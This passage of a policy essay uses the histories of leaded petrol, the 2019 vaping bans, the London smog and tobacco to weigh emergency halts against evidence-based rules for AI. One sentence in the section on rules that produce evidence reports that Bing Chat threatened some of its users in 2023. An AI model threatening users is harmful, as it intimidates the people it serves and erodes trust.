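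These features suggest when a halt is more likely, but a handful of cases cannot show how often the common assumption holds. Emergencies sometimes lead to halts, as when the US government withdrew Anthropic's best models for twenty days in June 2026. The institute counted more than 1,200 AI bills in US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Researchers could classify those bills by the speed of the harm and the severity of the remedy, then compare bills that affected similar groups and left people with similar substitutes. If sudden harms still led to more halts, the framing would probably matter in its own right.

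People can call for urgent action against harm that builds up slowly, so the urgent way Padilla and Albanese spoke about children doesn't show that their policies came from an emergency framing. If researchers classified a harm as acute whenever a politician demanded a quick response, the link between emergencies and halts would be true almost by definition. To avoid this, they would have to classify each harm by how it happens and record the politician's language separately.

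## Whether emergency bans stop slow harm: leaded petrol and vaping

A sudden disaster can win support for banning a product that also does slow damage. American officials had that opportunity in 1924, when workers making an additive for leaded petrol died of lead poisoning, and again in 2019, when thousands of people who vaped were hospitalised with lung injuries. Both times, cities or states responded with emergency bans. Leaded petrol was back on sale in about a year and did not disappear from American roads until 1996. The vaping bans had mixed results.

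### The refinery deaths and the halt of 1925

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", the rattle that occurs when fuel burns too abruptly. Six weeks before the company put leaded petrol on sale in February 1923, the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked whether anyone had considered the fuel's effect on public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had thought seriously about the question but had no experimental data.

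The first deaths were among workers who made the additive. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that five men died in late October 1924 after working at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the 49 men in the unit had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the Bayway toll at seven dead and 33 in hospital. The lower figure of five deaths matches the count in the first week. Kovarik also reports ten deaths at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, later counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings across all the plants, and complained that no government agency had compiled an authoritative list.

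Drivers never handled the concentrated additive that killed these men. Time's contemporary report, *Science: Tetraethyl Lead*, put the amount in petrol at about one part in 1,000. It distinguished the danger in the factories from the possible dangers to people who handled the fuel and to everyone who breathed the exhaust. The bans that followed did not all address the same danger.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years. In January 1925, New York State's health council adopted a much narrower rule that prohibited sales of concentrated tetraethyl lead but exempted refineries and filling stations, which could still add it to petrol. Henderson (1925) complained to Cumming that the rule "virtually authorizes the sale of ethyl gas to the public". A motorist could therefore buy leaded petrol legally in Buffalo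 but risk punishment on reaching New York City.

On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell tetraethyl lead, stopped distributing it. The government's own account gives this date, although Rosner and Markowitz place the decision at the end of a conference that Cumming held on 20 May. The conference passed a resolution endorsing the halt, which had already begun. The halt was voluntary. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming told the conference that no federal law gave him authority over interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful.

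### Henderson's argument that lead accumulates

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poisonous gases, was the strongest critic at the conference. He argued that the body stores lead it cannot excrete, so a small daily dose can eventually poison someone. Many painters and printers already carried about as much lead as they could tolerate. Even a little more from car exhaust could make large numbers of them ill.

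Henderson estimated the dose from measurements of carbon monoxide. Each litre of carbon monoxide in exhaust came with a little over a milligram of lead, if none of the lead stayed in the car. In a busy street, carbon monoxide made up about one part in 10,000 of the air. Someone breathing 4,500 litres of that air in ten hours would take in about 0.45 litres of carbon monoxide and roughly half a milligram of lead. A toxicologist he cited thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson's figure was an upper estimate, because some lead did stay in the engine and exhaust pipe, but it left little margin for people who were already taking in lead at work.

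Other doctors explained why the lack of illness so far proved little. Joseph Aub of Harvard pointed out that many people in the early studies had absorbed lead without feeling ill, and would absorb more with longer exposure. He calculated that putting the additive in all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year. Haven Emerson of Columbia University said that deaths were a poor measure of an industrial hazard, and asked how many days of work the survivors had lost. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, accepted that a factory could protect its own workers, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

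Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make petrol go further. He said his company could not give it up on the basis of fears and would need proof of harm. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, had some evidence that supported Howard's position. His staff had interviewed 170 people in Detroit who had handled the fluid or the fuel for an average of more than 11 months, and found that it had made none of them seriously ill. Vaughan thought health officers therefore had no reason to stop sales, though he also wanted further research.

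The two sides agreed that seven medical experts would carry out a publicly funded study, with a target date of 1 January 1926. The experts had about seven months to investigate a poison that their colleagues had just described as accumulating over years.

### What the 1926 study could detect

The committee sent investigators to south-western Ohio, where drivers had used leaded petrol the longest. They examined 252 men in five groups, according to the committee's report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline* (1926), which the US Public Health Service published.

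| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Factory workers exposed to large amounts of lead dust |

The study was careful for its time. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so that the other doctors and the laboratory staff did not know his group. They looked for lead in his faeces, for specks in his red blood cells that can indicate lead absorption, and for weakness in his forearms. Group E, made up of men known to face a lead hazard, served as a check that these tests could detect its effects.

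The drivers in groups A and B had almost identical results. About 15% of group D, the garage workers who handled leaded petrol, excreted at least 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash (the residue left after burning the sample), compared with over 80% of group E. Group D showed somewhat more lead absorption than group C, but the doctors found no clear lead poisoning in any of the men who used leaded petrol.

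Such a study could detect poisoning that developed within months, but it had little chance of finding slow harm:

- **Time.** The men had used leaded petrol for a median of about two years, and the committee said that its negative result held only for that period.
- **People.** They were all adult men in work. The study included no children, and anyone too ill to work would have been missing.
- **Dose.** Leaded petrol never made up more than 5% of sales in either city, so the streets contained far less lead than they would once most drivers used it. The comparison group in Dayton also breathed the same city air.
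- **Symptoms.** The doctors asked about memory but did not test intelligence.

The groups were also small. By a common rule of thumb, a study that finds no cases among n people can rule out only rates above about 3/n. Groups B and D had 134 men in total, so as many as one in 45 similar workers could have been developing lead poisoning without the study finding a case.

In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol of the strength it had studied, provided suitable regulations controlled its use. But it warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body led to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

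The Public Health Service then drafted rules for the states to adopt. They would require factories to examine workers regularly, garages to have ventilation, and filling stations to warn customers not to use leaded petrol for cleaning. They would also limit the amount of additive in each gallon. These rules made another Bayway less likely but did little about the lead that would build up in streets as sales grew. The companies could resume selling before anyone had arranged the longer study.

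### Who paid for the research

The government never carried out the continuing study that the committee had requested, according to Rosner and Markowitz. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, wrote that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further work, supervised by the Public Health Service. Ethyl and its partners financed most research on leaded petrol for the next four decades. Much of it came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati while he was also Ethyl's medical director.

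Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), the level at which he saw clinical symptoms. Other scientists noticed in 1925 that the comparison subjects in his company-funded work, who supposedly had no exposure to lead, were excreting it. David Edsall of Harvard told the conference that this made the results unusable. Kehoe took it as evidence that everyone naturally carried some lead. If he was wrong, his standard of health was based on people who had already absorbed pollution.

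Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the error while working out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In a 1965 article, he wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The typical level in modern people therefore couldn't be assumed to be natural or safe. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could refute it. Patterson lost some of his research funding. Measurements of lead in Arctic ice and ocean sediments later confirmed his main finding.

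### How leaded petrol ended

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural, but he had not measured what it did to them. In 1979 the American researcher Herbert Needleman published a study of schoolchildren near Boston, using their milk teeth as a record of past exposure. He compared 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth to 100 with low levels. After he allowed for differences between the families, the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels also rated those with more lead as more distractible. A doctor checking for the classic symptoms of lead poisoning would not have found these effects.

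One study of children at a single age could not prove that lead had caused the difference. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but official reviews cleared him. Researchers in other countries also found similar effects.

By then regulators had already begun to remove the lead, partly because it ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers used the converters to make the deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, attributes the removal of lead from petrol to the converters. But Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe a separate limit that they drafted at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1973 to protect health. Both mattered, because the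 converters created a need for unleaded fuel in new cars, while the health rule reduced the total lead that refineries used.

Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw out the EPA's limits in 1974. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, ruling that the law was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. Henderson had argued for much the same principle fifty years earlier. The permitted amount of lead fell to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986, from an average of 2.2 grams in 1973, and Congress's ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

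National health surveys found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, closely following the fall in the amount of lead refineries used. According to Kovarik, the average for children under six fell from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and paint, so petrol does not explain the whole decline, but *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants* concludes that petrol was probably the major factor.

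The phase-out could not undo the committed harm from past sales of leaded petrol, because lead had already settled in the soil. Mielke found high levels of lead in the soil in the centres of Baltimore and New Orleans, where children continued to take it in. In New Orleans, soil lead and children's blood lead fell after Hurricane Katrina washed cleaner sediment over the city in 2005, though people also moved and rebuilt their homes in those years.

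Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the discovery at General Motors. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls the additive "a catastrophe for global health". Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. They had to estimate exposure before 1976 from petrol sales, so the exact figure is uncertain. But on any plausible estimate, the slow harm reached far more people than the factory poisonings did.

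### The vaping bans of 2019

In the summer of 2019 doctors in Wisconsin and Illinois reported a cluster of severe lung injuries among young people who vaped. By February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 2,807 people who had been hospitalised or died, 68 of whom had died. The outbreak came while teenage vaping, a slower problem, was growing. In a 2019 national survey, 27.5% of high-school students said they had used an e-cigarette in the past month, up from 11.7% in 2017. Many of them risked becoming dependent on nicotine, and nobody knew what decades of vaping would do to their lungs.

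Several governors used emergency powers that autumn, but they banned different things.

| State | What the emergency measure banned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Flavoured nicotine products | A judge blocked the ban after about a month |
| New York | Flavoured nicotine products | A court blocked the ban; legislators passed a permanent one in 2020 |
| Massachusetts | All vaping products, for four months | Legislators permanently restricted flavours, and the governor ended the ban early |
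| Washington | Flavoured nicotine and cannabis products, for 120 days | The flavour ban expired; the state separately banned vitamin E acetate |

The main cause of the injuries was vitamin E acetate, an oil that illicit sellers had used to dilute THC, the ingredient in cannabis that makes people high. In December 2019, a team led by Benjamin Blount of the CDC reported finding it in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. About 82% of the patients who gave information said they had vaped THC, and most of those had bought it from friends, dealers or other informal sources. Another 14% reported using only nicotine. Some of them may have been hiding illegal drug use, but the CDC could not rule out other causes.

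A ban on flavoured nicotine could do almost nothing about contaminated cannabis oil. New York still adopted such a ban as an emergency measure less than two weeks after its health department announced, on 5 September, that it had found vitamin E acetate in patients' cannabis cartridges. The Massachusetts ban covered cannabis, but only what licensed shops sold, so it could have sent some customers to the illicit sellers whose products were causing most of the injuries. Hospital cases peaked in September, before or soon after most of the bans began. Public warnings and sellers' abandonment of vitamin E acetate probably explain more of the decline than the bans do.

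The governors of Michigan and New York could reply that they were mainly trying to protect teenagers from nicotine, and that restricting flavours was a reasonable way to do it. Michigan's health department had declared youth vaping an emergency. But the judge who blocked the state's rules doubted that it could skip the normal procedure, partly because officials had known about the rise in youth vaping for months. A serious harm can fail a legal test designed for sudden events if it builds up slowly.

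The share of high-school students who vaped fell to 19.6% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2024. The state bans account for only part of this fall. Congress raised the national age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and the lung injuries may have frightened some teenagers away from vaping. In February 2020 federal regulators also began to restrict flavoured cartridges but exempted disposable e-cigarettes. The proportion of high-school vapers who mostly used disposables rose from 2.4% to 26.5% within a year. Many teenagers therefore seem to have switched products instead of stopping.

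### What each measure missed

In both episodes the sudden harm and the slow harm had different causes, so the emergency could end while the slow harm continued. Workers at Bayway breathed or touched concentrated tetraethyl lead, while the public would breathe small amounts of lead from exhaust. Better ventilation and closed equipment could prevent the workers' poisoning without reducing the public's exposure. With vaping, sellers could end most of the lung injuries by removing vitamin E acetate, while teenagers went on using nicotine.

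The national halt of 1925 nevertheless covered the right product. While it lasted, much less new lead came out of exhaust pipes, although some customers in south-western Ohio were still using up old supplies. New York City's own ban lasted longer. The national halt failed because sales could resume once a study of about two years' exposure had found no clear poisoning, even though Henderson was worried about longer exposure. Proposals for an AI pause need to be checked for the same flaw, since six months of testing might reveal a dangerous capability but could not show what years of chatbot use do to children.

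In 1925 Henderson wanted a stricter test, under which no such substance would enter general use until someone had proved it harmless. That proof could have taken decades. Kovarik argues that the delay would have been bearable because refiners already knew other ways to prevent knocking, such as adding alcohol. General Motors' own researchers had studied alcohol for years, although they told the public that only lead would work. But some alternatives also carried slow risks. Howard reminded the conference that benzene, another additive already on sale, was a cumulative poison too.

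The government could have taken a middle course by allowing limited sales of leaded petrol while it paid for the continuing study, with blood tests in cities that used the petrol and a rule to stop sales if lead levels rose. The committee had proposed the monitoring but had no power to make sales depend on it. Massachusetts came closer to this in 2019. Its emergency vaping ban may have done little for the lung patients, but legislators used those months to pass permanent restrictions on flavoured nicotine products.

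### The London smog

The best case for using an emergency against slow harm is the London smog of 5 to 9 December 1952, when cold, still air trapped coal smoke over the city. Officials first put the death toll at about 4,000. In 2001 Michelle Bell and Devra Davis argued that it was closer to 12,000, because the government had blamed influenza for many deaths in the following weeks.

Ministers were slow to act. Harold Macmillan, then the housing minister, suggested in a memorandum that the government could do little but could "seem to be very busy". Under pressure from MPs and the press, the government appointed a committee led by the engineer Hugh Beaver. The committee considered the five days of smog and also the damage that ordinary smoke did all year, which it valued at about £250 million annually. After the MP Gerald Nabarro introduced a bill of his own, the government promised legislation,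 and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956.

The Act limited dark smoke from industry and let councils create areas where households could burn only smokeless fuels. Public grants helped people replace their fireplaces. Smoke levels in London fell greatly over the next two decades, and a similar fog in 1962 killed hundreds of people instead of thousands. Londoners were already switching to gas and electricity, so some of this improvement would have happened anyway, but the Act sped it up and made a return to coal fires harder.

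London succeeded largely because coal smoke caused both kinds of harm. It killed people during the fog and contributed to chronic bronchitis the rest of the year, so a law passed after the disaster would reduce the slow damage even if legislators were thinking mainly about the deaths. Households also had other ways to heat their homes and some help paying for them. The Act had no expiry date, and nobody could end it by showing that the air had been safe for a year or two.

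The disaster created the demand for action, but the controls took three and a half years to become law, so they were not an emergency ban. They also dealt mainly with visible smoke. Lead from car exhaust was invisible, and British drivers could buy leaded petrol until the end of 1999.

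## How much proof slow harm should need: tobacco

Cigarettes have killed far more people than the London smog, but no single week of deaths forced a government to act. Researchers had to prove the harm with statistics, and officials had to decide how much proof was enough. Strong evidence appeared in 1950, but American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966, and most restrictions on where people could smoke came decades later. Some people cite this delay as a reason to regulate AI before the evidence is complete. Others reply that AI differs from cigarettes in ways that make strong evidence more important.

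### Doll and Hill's patients

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought the rise came mostly from better diagnosis, while others suspected polluted air or tobacco. Two German studies in 1939 and 1943 had found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-language researchers rarely cited them until much later. Ernest Kennaway's statistical work in Britain also pointed to cigarettes, but according to the history *Medicine and the Public*, it had little influence because statistics did not yet seem a legitimate way to explain a disease.

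*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

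Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer (4.2%). Because nearly all the men smoked, the difference is clearer when expressed as odds. There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer and about 23 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, this is close to how many times more likely smokers are to develop it. The figure is imprecise because only two men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but chance would produce so large a difference less than once in a million such studies. The smokers with lung cancer also smoked more heavily, with 26% smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the smokers without cancer.

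The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have the disease. If that belief had biased the interviews, these people's answers would have resembled those of the lung cancer patients, but they resembled those of patients without the disease.

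Doll and Hill also considered whether lung cancer might lead people to smoke, but the patients had started smoking before they fell ill. They could not think of anything that would cause both the habit and a cancer 20 to 50 years later. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, which was puzzling, but Doll and Hill still concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer.

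### From British doctors to the Surgeon General

Because case-control studies rely on sick people's memories, Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking in the early 1950s and then tracked their deaths by cause. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that the study included 40,701 doctors and ran for 50 years. The first results came out in 1954.

By the 1960s the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among doctors who did not smoke. Among smokers it was 0.57 at 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. The heaviest smokers were about 32 times as likely to die of lung cancer as non-smokers. Yet only about one in 440 of them died of it each year, so a family doctor with a few dozen such patients could go years without seeing a case.

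In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a summary odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 case-control studies. In seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. The company had compared its workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population, which includes people too ill to work. It had not recorded which workers smoked. The 1926 study of leaded petrol had a similar weakness.

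### Hill's nine viewpoints

In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) listed nine "viewpoints" for judging whether one thing causes another. Epidemiologists still teach them.

| Viewpoint | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers and methods find the same thing? | The 1964 committee found the link in 36 studies of two kinds |
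| Specificity | Is the effect limited to certain people or illnesses? | Smoking raised deaths from lung cancer far more than deaths from other causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Patients smoked before they fell ill |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Death rates rose with each extra cigarette a day |
| Plausibility | Does biology offer an explanation? | Hill did not insist on this, because biological knowledge changes |
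| Coherence | Does the explanation fit other known facts? | Lung cancer had increased along with smoking and was commoner in men |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Researchers can follow people who give up smoking |
| Analogy | Do similar things cause similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence might be enough against another drug taken in pregnancy |

Hill said none of these was essential and none could settle the matter, but some American lawyers have treated them as a test that evidence must pass. The historian David Rosner (2015) writes that lawyers sometimes invoke them to persuade judges to disqualify the other side's experts.

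### The cost of acting

Hill ended by arguing that how much evidence people need before they act depends on what they lose if they turn out to be wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. But he wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone made people give up cigarettes, fatty food or a fuel they liked. His highest standard of proof therefore applied to cigarettes, a product he had done much to show was harmful. He added that meeting this standard did not require answering every critic first.

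Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, think this last part matters more than the nine viewpoints, although few people cite it. They would have officials compare the expected gains and losses of acting. In its simplest form, the rule is to act when

*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the exposure is harmful, *B* is the value of the harm that acting would prevent if so, and *C* is the cost of acting. A measure that costs £10 million and might prevent £100 million of harm is worth taking if the probability is above 10%. If it costs £90 million, the probability has to be above 90%.

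This rule also counts against extreme caution. Phillips and Goodman object to regulators who wait for proof of harm, but also to those who restrict a product until someone has proved it safe, as Yandell Henderson wanted for leaded petrol. They think both approaches rely on ignorance instead of the available evidence. Hill's example shows how easily people can underestimate the harm of restricting a product. He assumed that pregnant women would lose little without a drug for morning sickness, but the condition makes many of them very ill. One such drug, Bendectin, later left the American market and returned after researchers cleared it.

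The rule applies to each measure separately. A printed warning places almost no burden on smokers, while a ban takes away something they enjoy and may be addicted to. The evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify a warning many years before it is strong enough to justify a ban. By this standard, governments had enough evidence for a warning in 1950.

### How the industry used doubt

In January 1954 the main American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying that the link with cancer was unproven and promising to pay for research. Later that year an American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, describes how the companies emphasised uncertainty in public while their own research confirmed the danger. One executive later wrote, "Doubt is our product." The companies also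 supported organisations that called for more studies, which made the science look less settled than it was.

The strategy did not require the companies to prove that cigarettes were safe. As long as officials treated the harm as either proven or unproven, any remaining uncertainty was a reason to wait. Hill's approach leaves less room for this tactic, because a company would have to show that the danger was too unlikely to justify even a minor measure.

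The companies also weakened the measures that passed. The first American warning was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry had lobbied for that wording and opposed stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed for packets in South Dakota. The federal rule then overrode stricter state ones.

### Half a century of controls

Governments in Britain, the US and elsewhere added other measures in roughly this order.

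| Control | Early steps |
|---|---|
| Warnings | American packets from 1966; British packets from 1971 |
| Advertising limits | Britain ended cigarette adverts on television in 1965; the US banned them on television and radio from 1971 |
| Taxes meant to reduce smoking | California voters approved an extra 25 cents a packet in 1988 |
| Smoke-free laws | Minnesota required non-smoking areas in 1975; Ireland banned smoking in indoor workplaces, including pubs, in 2004 |
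| Litigation | The four largest American companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998 |
| International treaty | The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in 2005 |

The measures that restricted smokers least mostly came first, which fits Hill's argument. Smoke-free laws became easier to defend after studies in the 1980s linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer, because the laws could then be justified as protecting bystanders. But Hill's argument cannot explain why even the least restrictive measures took 15 years or more.

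Tobacco taxes reduced smoking somewhat long before governments used them for health. Doll and Hill noted that when Britain sharply raised tobacco duty in 1947, many people smoked much less, but often returned to or near their old level within months. A common estimate for rich countries is that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by about 4%.

Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented about 8 million early deaths in the US since 1964. Nearly 18 million Americans still died early from smoking in that time. The researchers had to estimate how much people would have smoked if nobody had warned them, and they did not separate the effects of taxes, warnings and other measures. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that the share of British men who smoked fell from 80% in 1950 to less than 30%. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors'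 cohort* attributes much of this decline to Doll's findings. Publishing the evidence may have been one of the most effective measures.

The harm from delay is harder to estimate. The historian Robert Proctor calculated that cigarettes cause about one lung cancer death for every three or four million smoked. Americans smoked more than 500 billion in 1963. If earlier warnings and taxes had cut smoking by a tenth for five years, they would have prevented roughly 60,000 to 80,000 deaths from lung cancer, as well as many from heart disease.

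By the time people learned that smoking was harmful, some of the harm could no longer be avoided. The 50-year follow-up of British doctors showed that lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than non-smokers. Stopping at 30 avoided almost all of this loss, but stopping at 60 gained back only about three years. A warning in 1950 would therefore have helped young smokers most, although few of them were ill yet.

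### The UK's generational ban

The UK has gone further than any of these controls. Partridge (2026), in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, reported in April that the Tobacco and Vapes Act had become law. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* explains that from 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even once they are adults. Adults may not buy it for them either. The rule also covers herbal smoking products and cigarette papers. ASH, a charity that campaigns against smoking, calls it "the beginning of the end for smoking" in *New year, new smokefree future*.

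The first people affected turn 18 on the day the ban begins, so no adult who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose that right. This largely avoids the problem that worried Hill, although it will restrict the choices of future adults. In 2050 a shop will be able to sell cigarettes to a 42-year-old but not to a 40-year-old. A later government could also repeal the law. New Zealand passed a similar one in 2022, and a new government repealed it in 2024 before it took effect.

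A generational rule would be harder to introduce for companion chatbots because so many American children already use chatbots. Legislators would have to either take chatbots away from existing users or start the rule with very young children.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see a similar danger of delay in AI policy. They argue that regulators who act only on strong evidence will neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies have no reason to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers also find subtle bias in a model much harder to detect than openly prejudiced remarks.

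Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, several of which address problems that also arose with tobacco.

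| Goal for AI | What happened with tobacco |
|---|---|
| Developers assess the risks of their frontier models and report the results | Companies confirmed the harm in private |
| Independent experts carry out their own assessments | Two of the industry's own studies had major defects |
| Developers monitor how people use their models and what effects they have | Doll and Hill had to recruit thousands of doctors themselves |
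| The law protects whistleblowers | Brown & Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research, after he spoke out in 1995 |
| Courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals | Much of the industry's research became public only through lawsuits |

Other goals include registering frontier models with the government and reporting serious incidents. Casper and colleagues think these steps have to be compulsory because lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since the records could help someone sue them. In February 2025 they judged that the US had fully met only one of the 15 goals, creating a national AI institute. California and New York have since required companies to report incidents and publish safety plans.

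Casper and colleagues reply to some who object that the rules would burden companies by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Others fear that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

A larger weakness is that most of the 15 goals would produce documents about developers and their models, while Doll and Hill's evidence came from people who smoked. To find slow harm from chatbots, researchers would need to follow users for years, and only the goal on monitoring after release comes close to requiring that.

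### What the California Report takes from tobacco

The California Report uses the same history mainly as a lesson about information. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks. They consider disclosure alone insufficient because the tobacco companies misled the public even when independent evidence was available, so they also want outsiders to check companies' claims. They argue that disclosure can also protect careful companies from lawsuits, since courts and customers can see which firms took precautions.

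If the federal AI law now being debated were weak and overrode stricter state laws, it would repeat what happened with cigarette warnings in South Dakota. Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal minimum that states can exceed would avoid this, though companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. They also describe cases, such as seat belts and building codes, where rules made products safer without stopping innovation.

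Casper and colleagues set a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The two are strikingly similar, but that does not show that the members of Congress were wrong. By 1965 dozens of studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas the letter concerned mass casualties from AI, which had not happened. A request for more evidence can be reasonable or a delaying tactic, depending on the situation. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, since Hill himself asked for strong proof before burdensome measures.

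### The case for waiting for better evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argues that "highly committal" measures should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe meaningless for lack of past data. For such risks, the *p* in the cost-benefit rule is a guess, and if *B* is the survival of humanity, almost any guess above zero would justify almost any measure.

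The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first identify AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot gives a criminal only advice he could find with a search engine, restricting it would make it less useful to honest users and achieve little. The California Report also recommends this test.

Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article's recommendations are too vague to tell whether policymakers have followed them. They also point out that five of the 17 authors had company ties, including to Meta, that the article did not list. These ties are worth knowing, but they do not refute the argument. The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California Report, which, like Casper and colleagues, supports rules that produce evidence. They disagree mostly about stricter measures, such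 as blocking a model's release, and about how long governments should wait before adopting them.

AI differs from cigarettes in four ways that affect how much evidence those measures need.

- **Benefits.** Smokers enjoy cigarettes, but AI can help people work, study and find new medicines. This raises the cost of acting, so by Hill's argument a ban on general-purpose AI needs even stronger evidence than a ban on cigarettes.
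- **Uses.** Almost everyone uses a cigarette in the same way. One chatbot may check a pupil's spelling and act as another's closest friend, and evidence about the friendship says little about the spelling.
- **Change.** A cigarette in 1954 was much like one in 1950. A chatbot can change every month, so by the time a ten-year study ends, nobody may still be using the version it began with.
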